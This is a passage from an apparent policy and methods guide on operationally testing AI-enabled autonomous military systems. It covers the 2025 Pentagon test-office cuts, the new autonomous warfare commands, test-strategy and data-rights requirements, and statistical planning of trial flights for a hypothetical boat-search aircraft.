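Hegseth ordered the reorganisation on 27 May 2025. His memorandum, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), limited the office to 30 civilian and 15 military posts, with at most one member of the Senior Executive Service, the top tier of the civil service. It also ended contractor support within seven days. The office could ask for contractors again after 60 days, subject to review by the Deputy Secretary. Hegseth appointed Carroll Quade, a Navy testing official, to perform the Director's duties.

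Published accounts give several different sizes for the office before the cut:

- The office had authority for 126 civilian posts, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress.
- It had filled 106 of those posts, as Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports from GAO's findings.
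- It had 94 staff, 82 of them civilians, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025).

Much of the disagreement over how deep the cut was comes from using different starting points. Going from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30 is a 76% cut. Going from 94 people to 45 posts, civilian and military, is a cut of just over half, which is how a defence official described it at the time.

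The office later regained some posts. It had 45 civilian posts by September 2025, according to Military Times (2026), and still had 45 in January 2026, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the June report on the reorganisation. The recovery was uneven. In GAO's breakdown, the cyber programme went from 10 posts to 5 and back to 9, while land warfare went from 19 to 4 and recovered only to 5. Air warfare, the area most likely to review the search aircraft, went from 14 to 4 and then to 6. (The rows for May 2025 add up to 89 instead of 126, probably because they omit units that the office abolished.)

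The office's list had about two programmes per authorised civilian post before the cut and almost four in January 2026, even though the list had become much shorter. This suggests that the office cut its list proportionally less than its staff. The measure is crude because it counts administrative staff, leaves out military officers and contractors, and treats all programmes alike, although a submarine takes more work to review than a radio.

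Action officers, the staff who assess individual programmes, told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They pointed to a particular gap in electronic warfare, which includes jamming and is therefore relevant to any aircraft that depends on a radio link. For about two months they lost access to test data held by the Institute for Defense Analyses, because the department had stopped work on its support contract. With fewer secure rooms, they found it harder to work on classified programmes.

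The office also lost standing, which matters because its reviewers often have to tell a general that a long-planned trial is too small. Its deputy directors had been senior executives, roughly equal in rank to a two-star general, and could argue with the services' acquisition officials on equal terms. The office then gave their duties to action officers who had no supervisory rank and kept their existing jobs. The current Director told GAO that he was working to make the deputy jobs senior supervisory posts.

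### How many programmes left the list

GAO counted 265 programmes on the list in fiscal year 2024 and 173 in fiscal year 2025. From 2021 to 2024, the total had stayed between 237 and 266. Newspapers and members of Congress gave different figures for what seems to be the same reduction.

| Source | Before | After | Apparent basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO | 265 | 173 | All programmes on the list, by fiscal year |
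| POGO | 251 | 152 | Programmes flagged for operational testing |
| Warren and Norcross | 251 | 157 | Programmes on the list, less the 94 they counted as removed |

The most likely explanation for the gap between the first two rows is that GAO included programmes listed only for live fire or developmental oversight, such as the XM7, and POGO did not. Nobody has confirmed this, and the two sets of figures may also come from different dates. The third row comes from an October 2025 letter by Warren and Norcross, as reported in Breaking Defense's *Lawmakers press Pentagon on cuts to oversight of key missile defense programs* (2025). The 157 comes from subtraction, and nobody has publicly explained why it differs from POGO's figure by five. The total after about 90 removals was 173, but Breaking Defense mistakenly treated this as the total before them.

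GAO found that some programmes left oversight because they had finished testing, merged with others or been cancelled. The drop of 92 programmes therefore overstates how many active weapons lost their outside reviewer. The removals worth debating are those where the office decided that oversight was no longer necessary.

The list covers an even smaller share of efforts on the rapid prototyping and fielding route, formally the middle tier of acquisition. In February 2026 it included 15 of roughly 110, or about one in seven. Congress had given the office $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 specifically to oversee more of them. Action officers told GAO they worried that the services could use this route to avoid some operational and live fire testing. The route is becoming more popular, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026). If the search aircraft is a rapid prototyping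 effort, its programme manager should expect it to be off the list until someone confirms otherwise.

### How strong GAO's evidence is

GAO concluded that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity and increased the risk that troops would receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls". As Military Times points out, this is a finding about risk. GAO did not identify a case in which understaffing had let a defective system reach troops.

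Staffing records and the list itself are good evidence that capacity was lost. The evidence that risk has increased comes largely from action officers, who know the work best but may be inclined to see danger in the cuts because their colleagues have just lost their jobs. Their claim is still plausible, because an overstretched reviewer is likely to read a plan less closely, and one who has never worked on jamming may not notice that a trial includes no jamming.

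A shortage of confirmed cases is weak evidence that the cuts did no harm, because the reviewers who would have documented a shortfall are the ones who left. A defect missed in testing may stay hidden until a unit runs into it in combat. Researchers could get better evidence by comparing programmes that left the list with similar ones that stayed. They could look at how many trial flights each programme made, how often its test plan included jamming or bad weather, and how many faults units reported in the first year of use.

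GAO also found that the changes had streamlined some of the office's processes. It made no formal recommendations but raised several questions for Congress, including whether the law should require the office to oversee rapid acquisition efforts and whether the department needs its own store of digital test data.

### The department's case and its critics

In his memorandum, Hegseth argued that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that the law did not require, and that these slowed the delivery of weapons. He put the savings at more than $300 million a year. In November 2025 he gave a broader reason for changing how the department buys weapons: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Acquisition risk is the chance that the department spends money on something flawed. Operational risk, in this argument, is the danger to troops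 who fight without equipment they need. A unit under drone attack may be better off with an imperfect jammer now than with a well-tested one in three years.

Quade made a more technical case in DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). He wanted the office to use data from a programme's whole life, including the contractor's tests, developmental tests and early use by units, so testers would not have to repeat work. He also wanted testers to join programmes earlier, when faults cost less to fix. He maintained that the office had kept its objectivity and independence throughout.

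The department and its auditors mostly agree that testers should be involved early. In December 2025, GAO urged the department to bring testers into acquisition planning and to test in repeated rounds. The department accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations in full and five in part, but Warren and Norcross wrote in August 2026 that it had not yet acted on any of the 13 (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). Joining a programme early also takes more of a tester's time, since someone has to attend the design meetings as well as the final trial, and a smaller office will find that difficult.

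In that letter they complained mainly that the department had produced no analysis to justify the cuts. They asked for the studies behind the $300 million estimate and for a plan to test the weapons no longer on the list. Congress had also ordered a report on the effects of the reorganisation within 60 days of passing its 2026 spending law, but the office missed that deadline and had still not delivered the report by May. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, had called the reorganisation "reckless and damaging" when Hegseth announced it.

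The critics also suspected that the cuts stemmed from concern about the office's plans to oversee Golden Dome, the administration's proposed missile shield. Breaking Defense cites a Defense News report that this was the main reason. Several missile-warning programmes that might support the shield later left the list. Quade told Warren that the office would work out the right level of oversight for Golden Dome with others in the department. Neither the timing nor the Defense News report proves the motive, but the kind of analysis that Warren and Norcross requested would help to settle it.

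Section 904 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 now requires the Secretary to request enough money for the office to do its legal duties. Warren and Norcross argue that GAO's findings show the department is not meeting this requirement. Responsible Statecraft, an online magazine that often criticises military spending, reports that the department proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds for fiscal year 2027.

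Hegseth's argument about risk is strongest for cheap equipment with obvious faults, such as a drone that will not take off, because users find out at once and can send it back. It is much weaker for a system whose errors users cannot see. When the search aircraft flies past a boat without recognising it, the pilot receives no report and has no reason to suspect a mistake. The unit could use the aircraft for months and learn very little about how often this happens, but testers could measure it in a few days by running a trial in which they know where every boat is. Fielding the aircraft early and skipping that trial would therefore raise both acquisition risk and operational risk.

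### The new organisations for autonomous systems

While the operational test office was shrinking, the department created new bodies to get autonomous systems to troops faster. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported at the start of July that Hegseth had ordered the creation of a portfolio manager for unmanned systems. According to National Law Review, a legal news site, this is a small Pentagon office that advises on spending and coordinates the services' work. It is also meant to try a new way of buying equipment, which connects operators with developers and manufacturers and emphasises rapid testing. The services keep most of the money and run most of the programmes.

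On 30 September 2026 Hegseth gave the portfolio manager's office a larger task, which he named Project Agincourt. Its staff are to set up a four-star headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command, to bring together the military's scattered drone efforts. Owen West, who took leave from running the Defense Innovation Unit, leads the project with Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL who has developed unmanned systems. Both report directly to Hegseth.

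The National Law Review article predicts that a separate body, Joint Task Force Autonomous Warfare, will handle operational testing, training and deployment, while the portfolio manager will handle technology development and developmental testing. This division is the article's interpretation, so a programme manager should ask for the written assignment before relying on it.

*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memorandum of 30 November in which West and Strasiser set the timetable. The department is to consult Congress on the command's powers by 31 December, nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command working at a basic level by 1 October 2027. Vincent reports no decision about who will test the command's equipment.

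Accounts differ on whether the command needs a new law. Vincent reports that it does. National Law Review argues that the President can create the command under existing powers, as he did when he re-established Space Command in 2019, and must then notify Congress. On that view, the special powers over budgets and buying that Hegseth wants may still need new legislation. If Congress does not act, West and Strasiser plan for the Secretary to delegate the powers he already has.

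The Senate's own version, Section 917 of its Armed Services Committee's defence bill for fiscal year 2027, would authorise a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command with its own budget line, career fields and operational test authority. In October 2026 the provision was in the Senate's bill only, and West and Strasiser's fallback plan suggests the question was still open at the end of November. Anyone planning a trial will therefore need to check whether the final act creates a command with test authority. It may appear under a different section number, since provisions often move when the two chambers merge their bills.

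On 1 October the Army's acting secretary ordered the Army to set up a new Futures and Autonomous Systems Command and appoint a single acquisition executive for autonomy. He also told it to speed up fielding by fiscal year 2028 in several areas, including teams of crewed and uncrewed systems. An Army version of the search aircraft would fall into that group, so its testers would have to work to the same date.

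### When one organisation both fields and tests

A command or task force that both tests and deploys autonomous systems would have the same incentive to judge them favourably as the services had before Congress created the operational test office. Project Agincourt's leaders have a deadline of October 2027, and no one responsible for meeting it would welcome a bad test result that summer.

The services, however, already field and test their own equipment, and they separate the two jobs by having their test agencies report to the service chief. The new command could do the same by having its testers report directly to the four-star commander, which would give them about as much independence as the Army's testers have now. The commander, like a service chief, would still want the equipment to succeed, so outside review would matter more than the command's internal reporting lines.

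The equipment that the command is most likely to buy may get no outside review. Inexpensive drones will often cost too little to go on the oversight list automatically, and few rapid acquisition efforts are on it. Creating a command would not repeal the laws on operational testing, so a major programme would still need the Director's report before full production. The command's own testers could make the final judgement on all smaller programmes.

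There is a reasonable case for keeping testers close to users and developers. An autonomous system may get new software every few weeks, so a separate agency that arrives once a year would assess a version no longer in use. Troops who work beside the developers can report a confusing display and try a new one within the week. Most of this is developmental work, though, and people who helped choose the new display are poorly placed to judge whether a pilot who has never seen it will understand it. One organisation could do the weekly work and still leave the final judgement to testers who had no part in the design.

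Combining testing with training creates a further difficulty for machine teammates. Suppose pilots in a trial accept too many false reports from the search aircraft. The classifier may be poor, the display may hide the classifier's uncertainty, or the training course may have taught pilots to rely on the classifier too much. A task force that designed the course and is waiting to deploy the aircraft has an incentive to blame whichever is quickest to fix. Its pilots may also have spent months with the aircraft and learned its quirks, so they would no longer be the typical users that the law requires.

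The programme manager can reduce these problems even if the aircraft is not on the list. The trial can use pilots from an ordinary squadron, and testers from another service can review the plan and watch the flights. It is also worth asking the Director to add the aircraft to the list, but the office has six civilian posts for all of air warfare and may well decline.

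## Writing the test strategy and securing the data

The search aircraft needs an approved test strategy before operational testing can start, whether or not the operational test office agrees to oversee it. The rules for writing one are in the Department of Defense's *Test and Evaluation Master Plans and Test and Evaluation Strategies* (2024) ("the strategy manual"). If a programme is not on the oversight list, the milestone decision authority approves the strategy and its projected funding. The final draft is normally due at least 30 days before the decision it supports.

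A programme must have a test strategy to enter the rapid prototyping and fielding route, so the working group has to write it before much of the aircraft is ready to test. The early deadline is useful because testers of a learned system need access to the developer's data, and the programme can negotiate that access most easily before it signs the contract.

### The eleven required items

The Department of Defense's AI test manual lists eleven requirements for the test strategy of an AI-enabled or autonomous system. They fall into nine groups.

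| Purpose | What the strategy needs |
|---|---|
| Risk | A basis in two assessments, one of risks to the mission and one of how much independent testing the system needs |
| Description | Data cards; model cards |
| Datasets | A process for building and maintaining the test dataset and the independent test dataset |
| Metrics | Measures such as accuracy, precision and recall, and a way to derive others from the mission |
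| Simulation | The simulations that testers will use, and a plan for checking them |
| People | A strategy for evaluating human-machine teaming |
| Ethics | Evidence that the system follows the department's five AI ethical principles |
| Safety | A strategy for evaluating safety in critical AI functions |
| After fielding | The measures that testers will repeat in service; a plan for monitoring changes that may call for more testing |

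Accuracy can be a misleading metric when targets are rare. If one image in 100 shows a boat, a classifier that never reports a boat is right 99% of the time. Precision and recall would expose this failure. For the search aircraft, it is also useful to measure false reports per flight hour, since each one takes the pilot away from other work.

Simulation can combine live elements (real people using real equipment), virtual ones (real people using simulated equipment) and constructive ones (simulated people and equipment). The department particularly wants simulation for rare and dangerous conditions. For example, testers can put a pilot in a simulator and have the search aircraft lose its link on a collision course, which would be too dangerous to do in flight.

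The five ethical principles are that AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Testers can't measure these words directly, so the strategy has to turn them into specific tests, which is easy for some of them. "Governable" includes the ability to disengage or switch off a system that misbehaves, so testers can order the aircraft to stop searching and time its response. "Equitable" means fair and unbiased, so testers could check whether a boat classifier mistakes one region's fishing boats for patrol boats more often than another's.

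The working group can find methods in other sources, including the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) and the testing frameworks that the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2024) announced on 20 May 2024. The frameworks cover AI models, systems integration, users and operational testing. They are about seven months older than the AI test manual, so the strategy should follow the manual where the two differ.

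Testing the model separately from the whole aircraft is worthwhile because preparing a good model for installation can make it worse. Engineers often compress a model to fit a small onboard computer, and the compressed version may miss boats that the original found. The department therefore has testers consider the effects of compression and conversion when they evaluate the installed model.

### Assessing the risks

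In a mission-based risk assessment, the working group examines what could stop a unit from completing its mission with the system. It considers the mission, the terrain and weather, and the enemy, including threats aimed at the AI. The group draws on statistics, simulations and expert judgement, and revises the assessment as the design and the threats change.

The strategy manual illustrates the process with a method called system-theoretic process analysis, which treats accidents and mission failures as losses of control. The method suits autonomous systems because control can fail even when every part works. If the search aircraft reports a whitecap as a boat while its pilot is busy on the radio, the pilot may accept the report, fly to the spot and miss a real boat elsewhere. The working group would trace this failure to a decision made on poor information rather than to a broken part,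 and the trial should then include rough water and a busy pilot.

The other assessment, the risk-based level of test, determines how much independent testing a decision needs and how much earlier data testers can reuse. The factors include the system's complexity, the consequences of failure, the quality of the contractor's tests and how closely their conditions matched real operations. If the contractor's own staff flew the search aircraft over a calm lake, testers might reuse the fuel consumption figures but not the search results. Testers also need statistics to work out the number of trials.

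### Linking decisions to evidence

The integrated decision support key is a table that shows which decisions lie ahead, what the decision-makers need to know and which tests or simulations will supply the answers. The working group updates it as results come in. For the search aircraft, part of it might look like this:

| Decision | Question | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Begin the operational demonstration | Does the classifier work well enough to try with ordinary pilots? | Scores on the shared test dataset; developmental flights |
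| Buy more aircraft | Does a squadron find more boats with the aircraft than without it? | Scores on the independent test dataset; flights by ordinary pilots in clear air, haze and jamming |
| Release a retrained model | Has the new version become worse at anything? | Old and new versions run on fresh independent data; a short set of flights |

The main benefit is that gaps show up early. If the haze flights are due in March and the purchase decision in February, anyone reading the key beside the schedule can see that the decision-maker will have to decide without the results of those flights. The strategy manual requires the schedule to leave enough time to fix faults between tests and to analyse the results before the decision.

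The key also makes it harder to collect data for its own sake, because planners need some other reason to run a test that supports no decision. If a decision has no test to support it, they need to add one or acknowledge the limitation.

### Data cards and model cards

A data card records where a dataset came from, how people collected and labelled it, what they intend it for, and which choices could affect a model's performance. A model card is a short document that accompanies a trained model and gives its intended use, the evaluation method, and its scores under a range of relevant conditions.

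Testers learn most by reading the data card and the model card together. Suppose the search aircraft's data card shows that nine in ten training images come from summer flights, and the model card gives a recall of 92% in clear air but no figure for haze. The testers have a good reason to fly in haze, and they know the developer may have had few hazy images to train the model on.

The developer will usually supply most of the information on the cards, so testers should check it, for example by relabelling a sample of the images themselves. If the original labellers often called a large fishing boat a patrol boat, the model has learned the same mistake and will score well against test labels that contain it.

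### The four datasets

Testers need to keep track of four datasets, because each has a different purpose and a different set of people who may see it.

| Dataset | Purpose | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The model learns from it | The developer, and testers who need to examine it |
| Validation | The developer uses it to check learning and adjust settings | The developer, and testers who need to examine it |
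| Test | Developers and testers use it to measure the finished model | Both |
| Independent test | Testers use it to judge operational performance | Testers and the trusted agent, but not the developer |

"Validation" has a narrower meaning here than in the validation of a whole system. A validation dataset only helps the developer tune the model, for example by choosing how fast it learns.

The shared test dataset is useful for finding out why the developer and the testers get different scores for the same model on the same images. But it cannot support an independent judgement, because a developer who can see the test images can choose a model that happens to do well on them.

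This can happen without cheating. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of the classifier, each of which would find 80% of boats in the long run. On a test dataset with 100 boats, chance alone gives their scores a standard deviation of about four percentage points. If the versions' errors are unrelated, the best of the 20 will typically find about 87 boats. The developer delivers that version and honestly reports 87%, but it still finds 80% at sea. Real versions tend to miss the same boats, which makes the overestimate smaller, but the error is still in the developer's favour.

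The shared dataset may also come from the same population as the training data. If all the developer's images show calm water, a high score on more images of calm water is little evidence of how the system will perform in a storm. The independent dataset must therefore include new kinds of examples as well as familiar ones, and allow for faulty inputs such as images taken through a smeared lens. It may mix real and synthetic data, and should grow over time to cover more of the conditions the system will meet.

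The independent dataset must have no instance in common with the other three. This is a weak safeguard for sensor images, since two frames taken a second apart are separate instances that show almost the same scene. A stronger rule would reserve whole flights, or whole stretches of coast, and withhold every image of them from the developer.

The AI test manual is loosely worded on who may see which test data. In one paragraph, developers and testers share the "test datasets", but in a later one, test agencies withhold "the test datasets" for independent testing. The manual's definitions suggest that the later paragraph means the independent test dataset. The strategy should use that full name every time, or a contractor could cite the earlier paragraph and ask to see all the test data.

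When testers show the developer images of boats that the classifier missed, the developer can fix the problem, but the testers can no longer use those images to score the classifier independently. They can move the images to the shared dataset and replace them with new ones, provided the strategy includes money for more collection flights.

### The trusted agent

The programme manager has to appoint a trusted agent, who helps the test organisations identify, build and maintain the test datasets and keep the independent data away from the developer. For the search aircraft, this would involve checking the reserved images for overlaps with the training images, without revealing the reserved ones to the developer.

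Neither the AI test manual nor DoD Instruction 5000.98 defines the term in its glossary, so the strategy should name the agent and state what it may see and disclose. A government laboratory that had no part in building the classifier would be a good choice, but the developer's own data team would be a poor one even behind an internal barrier, because testers could not easily check that the barrier was working.

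The programme manager wants the aircraft to succeed, so letting the manager alone appoint the agent would be uncomfortable. The AI test manual partly addresses this by having the manager and the test organisations establish the agent together. The test organisations should insist on a real say in the choice, and on hearing about any leak directly from the agent.

### What the contract should secure

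The department's manuals bind its own organisations, so a contractor owes testers only what the contract and the law require. The Department of Defense therefore has programmes put an early version of the test strategy in the request for proposals, so that companies can include the cost of access in their bids. Taken together, the two manuals cover access to:

- training and validation datasets, with data cards and metadata (information about when, where and how someone collected the data)
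- trained models, including their structure and learned parameters, and the settings used in training
- the developer's configuration management network and computing environment
- the contractor's test plans before testing begins, and the data and reports afterwards
- safety documents, software emulations and descriptions of the interfaces between components
- the contractor's plans for fixing serious faults that government testers find

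Configuration records show which version of each component was in use at a given time. If the search aircraft performs well on Monday and badly on Thursday, testers need to know whether someone loaded a new model on Wednesday, because otherwise they might wrongly attribute the drop in performance to the weather.

Access to data does not always give testers the right to use it as they need. A contractor might let testers look at training images in its own office but forbid them to copy the images, pass them to an outside analyst or use them to train a replacement model. The AI test manual makes the programme manager responsible for ensuring that the working group has the data rights it needs to evaluate the model. A programme's intellectual property strategy, which covers its licences for software and related materials, should provide for all the uses testers expect.

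The contract should also specify file formats. In its instruction on operational testing, the Department of Defense tells programmes to avoid proprietary formats where possible. If testers need the contractor's own software to read a dataset, the test strategy must record that everyone has agreed to this.

### When the programme did not buy the rights

Testers who lack the developer's data can still put boats in the sea, fly the aircraft and count what it finds. If they have a working copy of the model, they can also run it on their own images. These tests provide evidence about outcomes, which may be enough to answer a simple question about a fixed piece of equipment.

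Without the developer's data, testers can't say how far their results apply. If an aircraft finds every boat off one coast, they can't tell whether it has learned to recognise boats in general or whether its training data included that coast. They also can't confirm that their independent images are new to the model, or reproduce the developer's reported scores. When the model fails, they may not be able to trace the failure to a gap in the training data.

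The programme can try to buy access later, but by then the company has no competitor and little reason to offer a good price. A cheaper compromise is to let the trusted agent work on the contractor's premises, compare the two sets of images and report only the overlaps. Testers would learn whether their data was independent, and the company would keep its images. This arrangement would not help the government retrain the model, so the company would still control future repairs.

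If no deal is possible, the working group must record the limitation in the strategy, propose a way to reduce its effect and identify the extra resources required. More flights over unfamiliar coasts would help, but their cost would reduce what the programme expected to save on data rights.

Under the instruction, a test is incomplete if required data is lost, corrupted or never gathered, unless the Director waives the requirement. The rule is sensible, but a planner who expects the contractor to refuse access to some data may leave it out of the plan, and the test will then count as complete without it. Reviewers should therefore check what a plan omits as well as whether the testers carried it out.

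### Involving testers before the contract

A programme can best prevent these problems when it writes its acquisition strategy, the document that sets out how it will buy the system. In its December 2025 report, GAO compared the department's test policies with the practices of leading companies and found that the policies did not fully reflect the practice of involving testers early. The gap was widest for major programmes and the rapid route, which account for most weapons spending.

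Five of GAO's 13 recommendations concern testers' input to acquisition strategies, including input on access to digital twins, which are computer models that exchange updates with the real system. The Defense Department accepted the two addressed to it, and the Army accepted its one. The Air Force and Navy partly agreed with theirs.

DoD Instruction 5000.98 already directs programme managers to include the working group in developing the acquisition strategy, the request for proposals and the contract. GAO wants test policies to require testers to contribute, and acquisition policies to require programmes to use what they contribute. That would probably help, because a manager under pressure to sign a contract is more likely to follow acquisition policy than test policy.

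The changes will be slow. In March 2026 the department planned to revise its test policies by the end of the year, and the Army and Navy planned to revise theirs by the end of 2027. The new acquisition policies were due by January 2028. The search aircraft's programme manager doesn't need to wait for these revisions and can ask a tester to read the draft contract now.

### A draft strategy for the search aircraft

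The outline below broadly follows the order of the strategy manual's template and adds the AI test manual's requirements. It assumes the aircraft is a rapid prototype and not on the oversight list. Two entries contain mistakes that are easy to make.

| Heading | Draft entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | This new strategy supports the decisions to begin the operational demonstration and to buy more aircraft. |
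| Mission and system | The aircraft finds boats ahead of a crewed aircraft and reports them to its pilot. Annexes contain the data card and model card. |
| Management | The working group includes an AI specialist, a human factors specialist and a squadron pilot. A government laboratory acts as trusted agent. |
| Main risks | The aircraft misses boats in haze, the pilot accepts false reports when busy, or jamming cuts the link. |
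| Decisions and evidence | The decision support key links each decision to its tests. |
| Datasets | The developer shares a test dataset with testers and sets aside a random tenth of its images as the independent test dataset. **(Fault 1)** |
| Metrics | Testers report precision and recall separately for clear air, haze and rough water, and count false reports per flight hour. |
| Simulation | Pilots face lost links and near collisions in a simulator that testers have checked against live flights. |
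| Human-machine teaming | Pilots rate their trust in the aircraft on a questionnaire after the last flight. **(Fault 2)** |
| Ethics and safety | Testers compare errors across types of boat, time the response to a stop command and check separation from the crewed aircraft. |
| After fielding | Testers repeat the main measures after any change of model, sensor or region. The programme monitors image quality and false reports. |
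| Limitations | No winter flights take place before the purchase decision. Synthetic images fill part of the gap, and the budget covers flights in January. |
| Resources | The programme needs two aircraft, eight boats, six squadron pilots, recording equipment and funding by fiscal year. |

The first fault is that the developer chooses and holds the data used to test its own model. A random tenth of its images will also include near-copies of the training images and omit any conditions the developer failed to collect. In the corrected entry, the testers would collect images on reserved flights over stretches of coast that the developer has not used. The trusted agent would check these for overlap with the training images, and the developer would not see them until the testers had finished scoring.

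The second fault is that a questionnaire records how pilots feel about the aircraft but not whether their trust is justified. A pilot who accepted three false reports and never found out may give it top marks. The corrected entry would keep the questionnaire and add a test in which testers place boats and decoys at known positions, then record which reports each pilot accepts or rejects. This requirement has to be in the strategy early, because the aircraft and the pilot's display must be able to record those choices, and the contractor will charge more to add recording equipment later.

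## Deciding how much testing is enough

The draft strategy for the search aircraft lists flights in clear air, in haze and over rough water, but it doesn't say how many. The programme manager will want few flights because they cost money, while testers need many to support a strong claim. Simple arithmetic can settle part of this disagreement. The rest depends on how far a result from one flight applies to another, which is harder to judge when the machine has learned its behaviour.

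### What a run of successes can show

Suppose the aircraft flies six times and finds the boat each time. An aircraft that finds the boat on only 68% of flights would do the same about one time in ten, so six successes rule out very little.

If the aircraft succeeds with probability *p* on each flight, and the flights are independent, the chance that all *n* flights succeed is *p*ⁿ. To claim with confidence *C* that the true rate is above *p*, testers need enough flights that an aircraft at or below *p* would have at most a 1 − *C* chance of a perfect record:

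*p*ⁿ ≤ 1 − *C*, which gives *n* ≥ ln(1 − *C*) / ln *p*

Showing a success rate of at least 90% with 90% confidence takes 22 flights without a failure. A system that succeeds 90% of the time has a 0.109 chance (0.9²¹) of completing 21 flights without a failure, which is just over the 0.10 allowed. For 22 flights, the chance is 0.098. Stronger claims require many more flights, and a single failure during testing also raises the number needed substantially.

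| Success rate to show | No failures, 90% confidence | One failure, 90% confidence | No failures, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 22 | 38 | 29 |
| 95% | 45 | 77 | 59 |
| 99% | 230 | 388 | 299 |

Testers would need 2,302 flights without an incident to show that the autonomous aircraft comes dangerously close to the crewed one on fewer than one flight in 1,000. Few programmes could fly that many, so evidence about rare dangers has to come partly from simulation and analysis of the design.

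A rule that allows no failures can also reject good systems. An aircraft with a true success rate of 95% exceeds the 90% requirement, but has only a 32% chance of completing 22 flights without a failure. Planning for more flights and allowing a few failures is fairer to the developer, but it costs more.

The testers must fix the number of flights and the definition of success in advance. An aircraft with a true success rate of 90% has about a one-in-ten chance of passing the 22-flight test. If the programme can run the whole test three times and report only the best result, that chance rises to 27%.

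### Where the assumptions fail

The rule assumes that flights are independent, that the success rate is constant, that the system doesn't change and that the flights resemble the missions in the claim. Repeated scenarios break the independence assumption. Suppose testers fly five times a day for nine days, for a total of 45 flights. Flights on the same day share weather, light and crew, so their results tend to be alike. If the correlation within each day is 0.5, then under a standard approximation the 45 flights are equivalent to only about 15 independent ones. Without failures, 15 independent flights support a claim of about 86%, rather than the 95% that 45 would support.

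Replaying a recorded image can fail to add evidence, because a fixed classifier will usually give the same answer each time. When it does, 230 replays of the same image count as one result.

The success rate also varies with conditions. If the aircraft finds 98% of boats in clear air and 60% in haze, and a fifth of its missions are in haze, its overall rate is about 90%. Testers who fly only in clear air have a 64% chance of recording 22 successes in a row. They may then report a rate above 90% to a squadron on a hazy coast, where the aircraft will miss four boats in ten.

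A learned model makes this problem harder, because testers can't safely infer its success rate in haze from its results in clear air. Retraining also breaks the assumption that the system stays the same, because a retrained model is strictly a new system and its test count starts again from zero.

In 2023 the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, asked what level of testing is necessary and sufficient for an AI-enabled system throughout its life, and expected the answer to differ considerably from the one for other systems. The formula is still useful as a lower limit. If a programme can't afford the number of flights the formula gives under ideal assumptions, it can't support the claim with live flights alone.

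### Spreading a few flights over many conditions

Suppose the testers care about visibility, the state of the sea, the size of the boat and the radio link, each at three levels. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations. Nine flights can still include every pair of levels:

| Flight | Visibility | Sea | Boat | Radio link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clear | Calm | Small | Normal |
| 2 | Clear | Choppy | Medium | Weak |
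| 3 | Clear | Rough | Large | Jammed |
| 4 | Haze | Calm | Medium | Jammed |
| 5 | Haze | Choppy | Large | Normal |
| 6 | Haze | Rough | Small | Weak |
| 7 | Rain | Calm | Large | Weak |
| 8 | Rain | Choppy | Small | Jammed |
| 9 | Rain | Rough | Medium | Normal |

This is a form of combinatorial testing, one of the methods the Department of Defense names in its AI test manual. It works well when most failures come from one condition or a combination of two.

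The nine flights include all 54 pairs of levels but only 36 of the 108 possible combinations of three. None includes a small boat in rough water in the rain. If rain and whitecaps hide small boats only when they occur together, all nine flights could succeed without revealing the fault. Nine flights are also too few to estimate success rates precisely. Only three are in haze, and if all three succeed, testers can claim with 90% confidence only that the success rate in haze is at least 46%.

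A failure can also be hard to explain. If only flight 6 fails, the cause might be haze with rough water, a small boat with a weak link, or several other pairs. In *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems*, Freeman and Kerr (2024) call this problem aliasing, which happens when two possible causes appear together so often that testers can't separate them. They led the work for the operational test office through the Acquisition Innovation Research Center, a partnership of universities. They point out that test designs that allow aliasing can be much smaller, because the number of runs grows only with the logarithm of the number of conditions.

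With a budget for 27 flights, the testers could fly the nine-flight plan three times or use a larger design that includes every combination of three levels. Either way, nine flights would be in haze. If all nine succeeded, they would support a claim of 77%. Repeating the plan would show how much results vary by chance. For a learned classifier, the larger design is probably the better start because untested combinations are a major worry. Testers can keep a few spare flights to repeat any that fail.

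Real trials rarely follow such a plan exactly, because testers cannot schedule weather such as haze. Freeman and Kerr note that combinatorial methods require testers to divide continuous conditions, such as the density of haze, into levels, and that the right divisions are not always clear.

The AI test manual also names fuzz testing, which feeds a system random and unexpected inputs, and differential testing, which compares the outputs of similar programs and treats differences as possible faults. Both can find software faults with little effort, but neither gives a success rate for real missions, because the inputs aren't a fair sample of what the aircraft will meet.

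### The manual's adequacy criteria

Under paragraph 3.3.b of the AI test manual, the operational test agency must define what will count as adequate testing. The Department of Defense gives two examples of measures. One is the diversity of the test data, meaning how much it differs from the training data. The other is how well the test data matches the operating environment, including whether it contains the combinations of features found there.

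Testers need data that is both similar to the patrol area and diverse. Data that matches the area perfectly may be too close to the training images, while very diverse data may show desert lakes and snowstorms that the squadron will never see.

Testers can measure the match by listing the pairs of conditions they expect in the patrol area and counting how many appear in their data. If they expect 50 pairs and have images of 40, the coverage is 80%, and they can add flights to capture the other ten. A pair counts as covered whether it appears in one image or 5,000, so testers should also report how often each pair occurs.

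The research team's software package, CODEX, makes these calculations for datasets. Freeman and Kerr report that models' performance varied more on test images with combinations missing from their training data than on images with combinations included in that data. This supports using coverage to look for weak spots.

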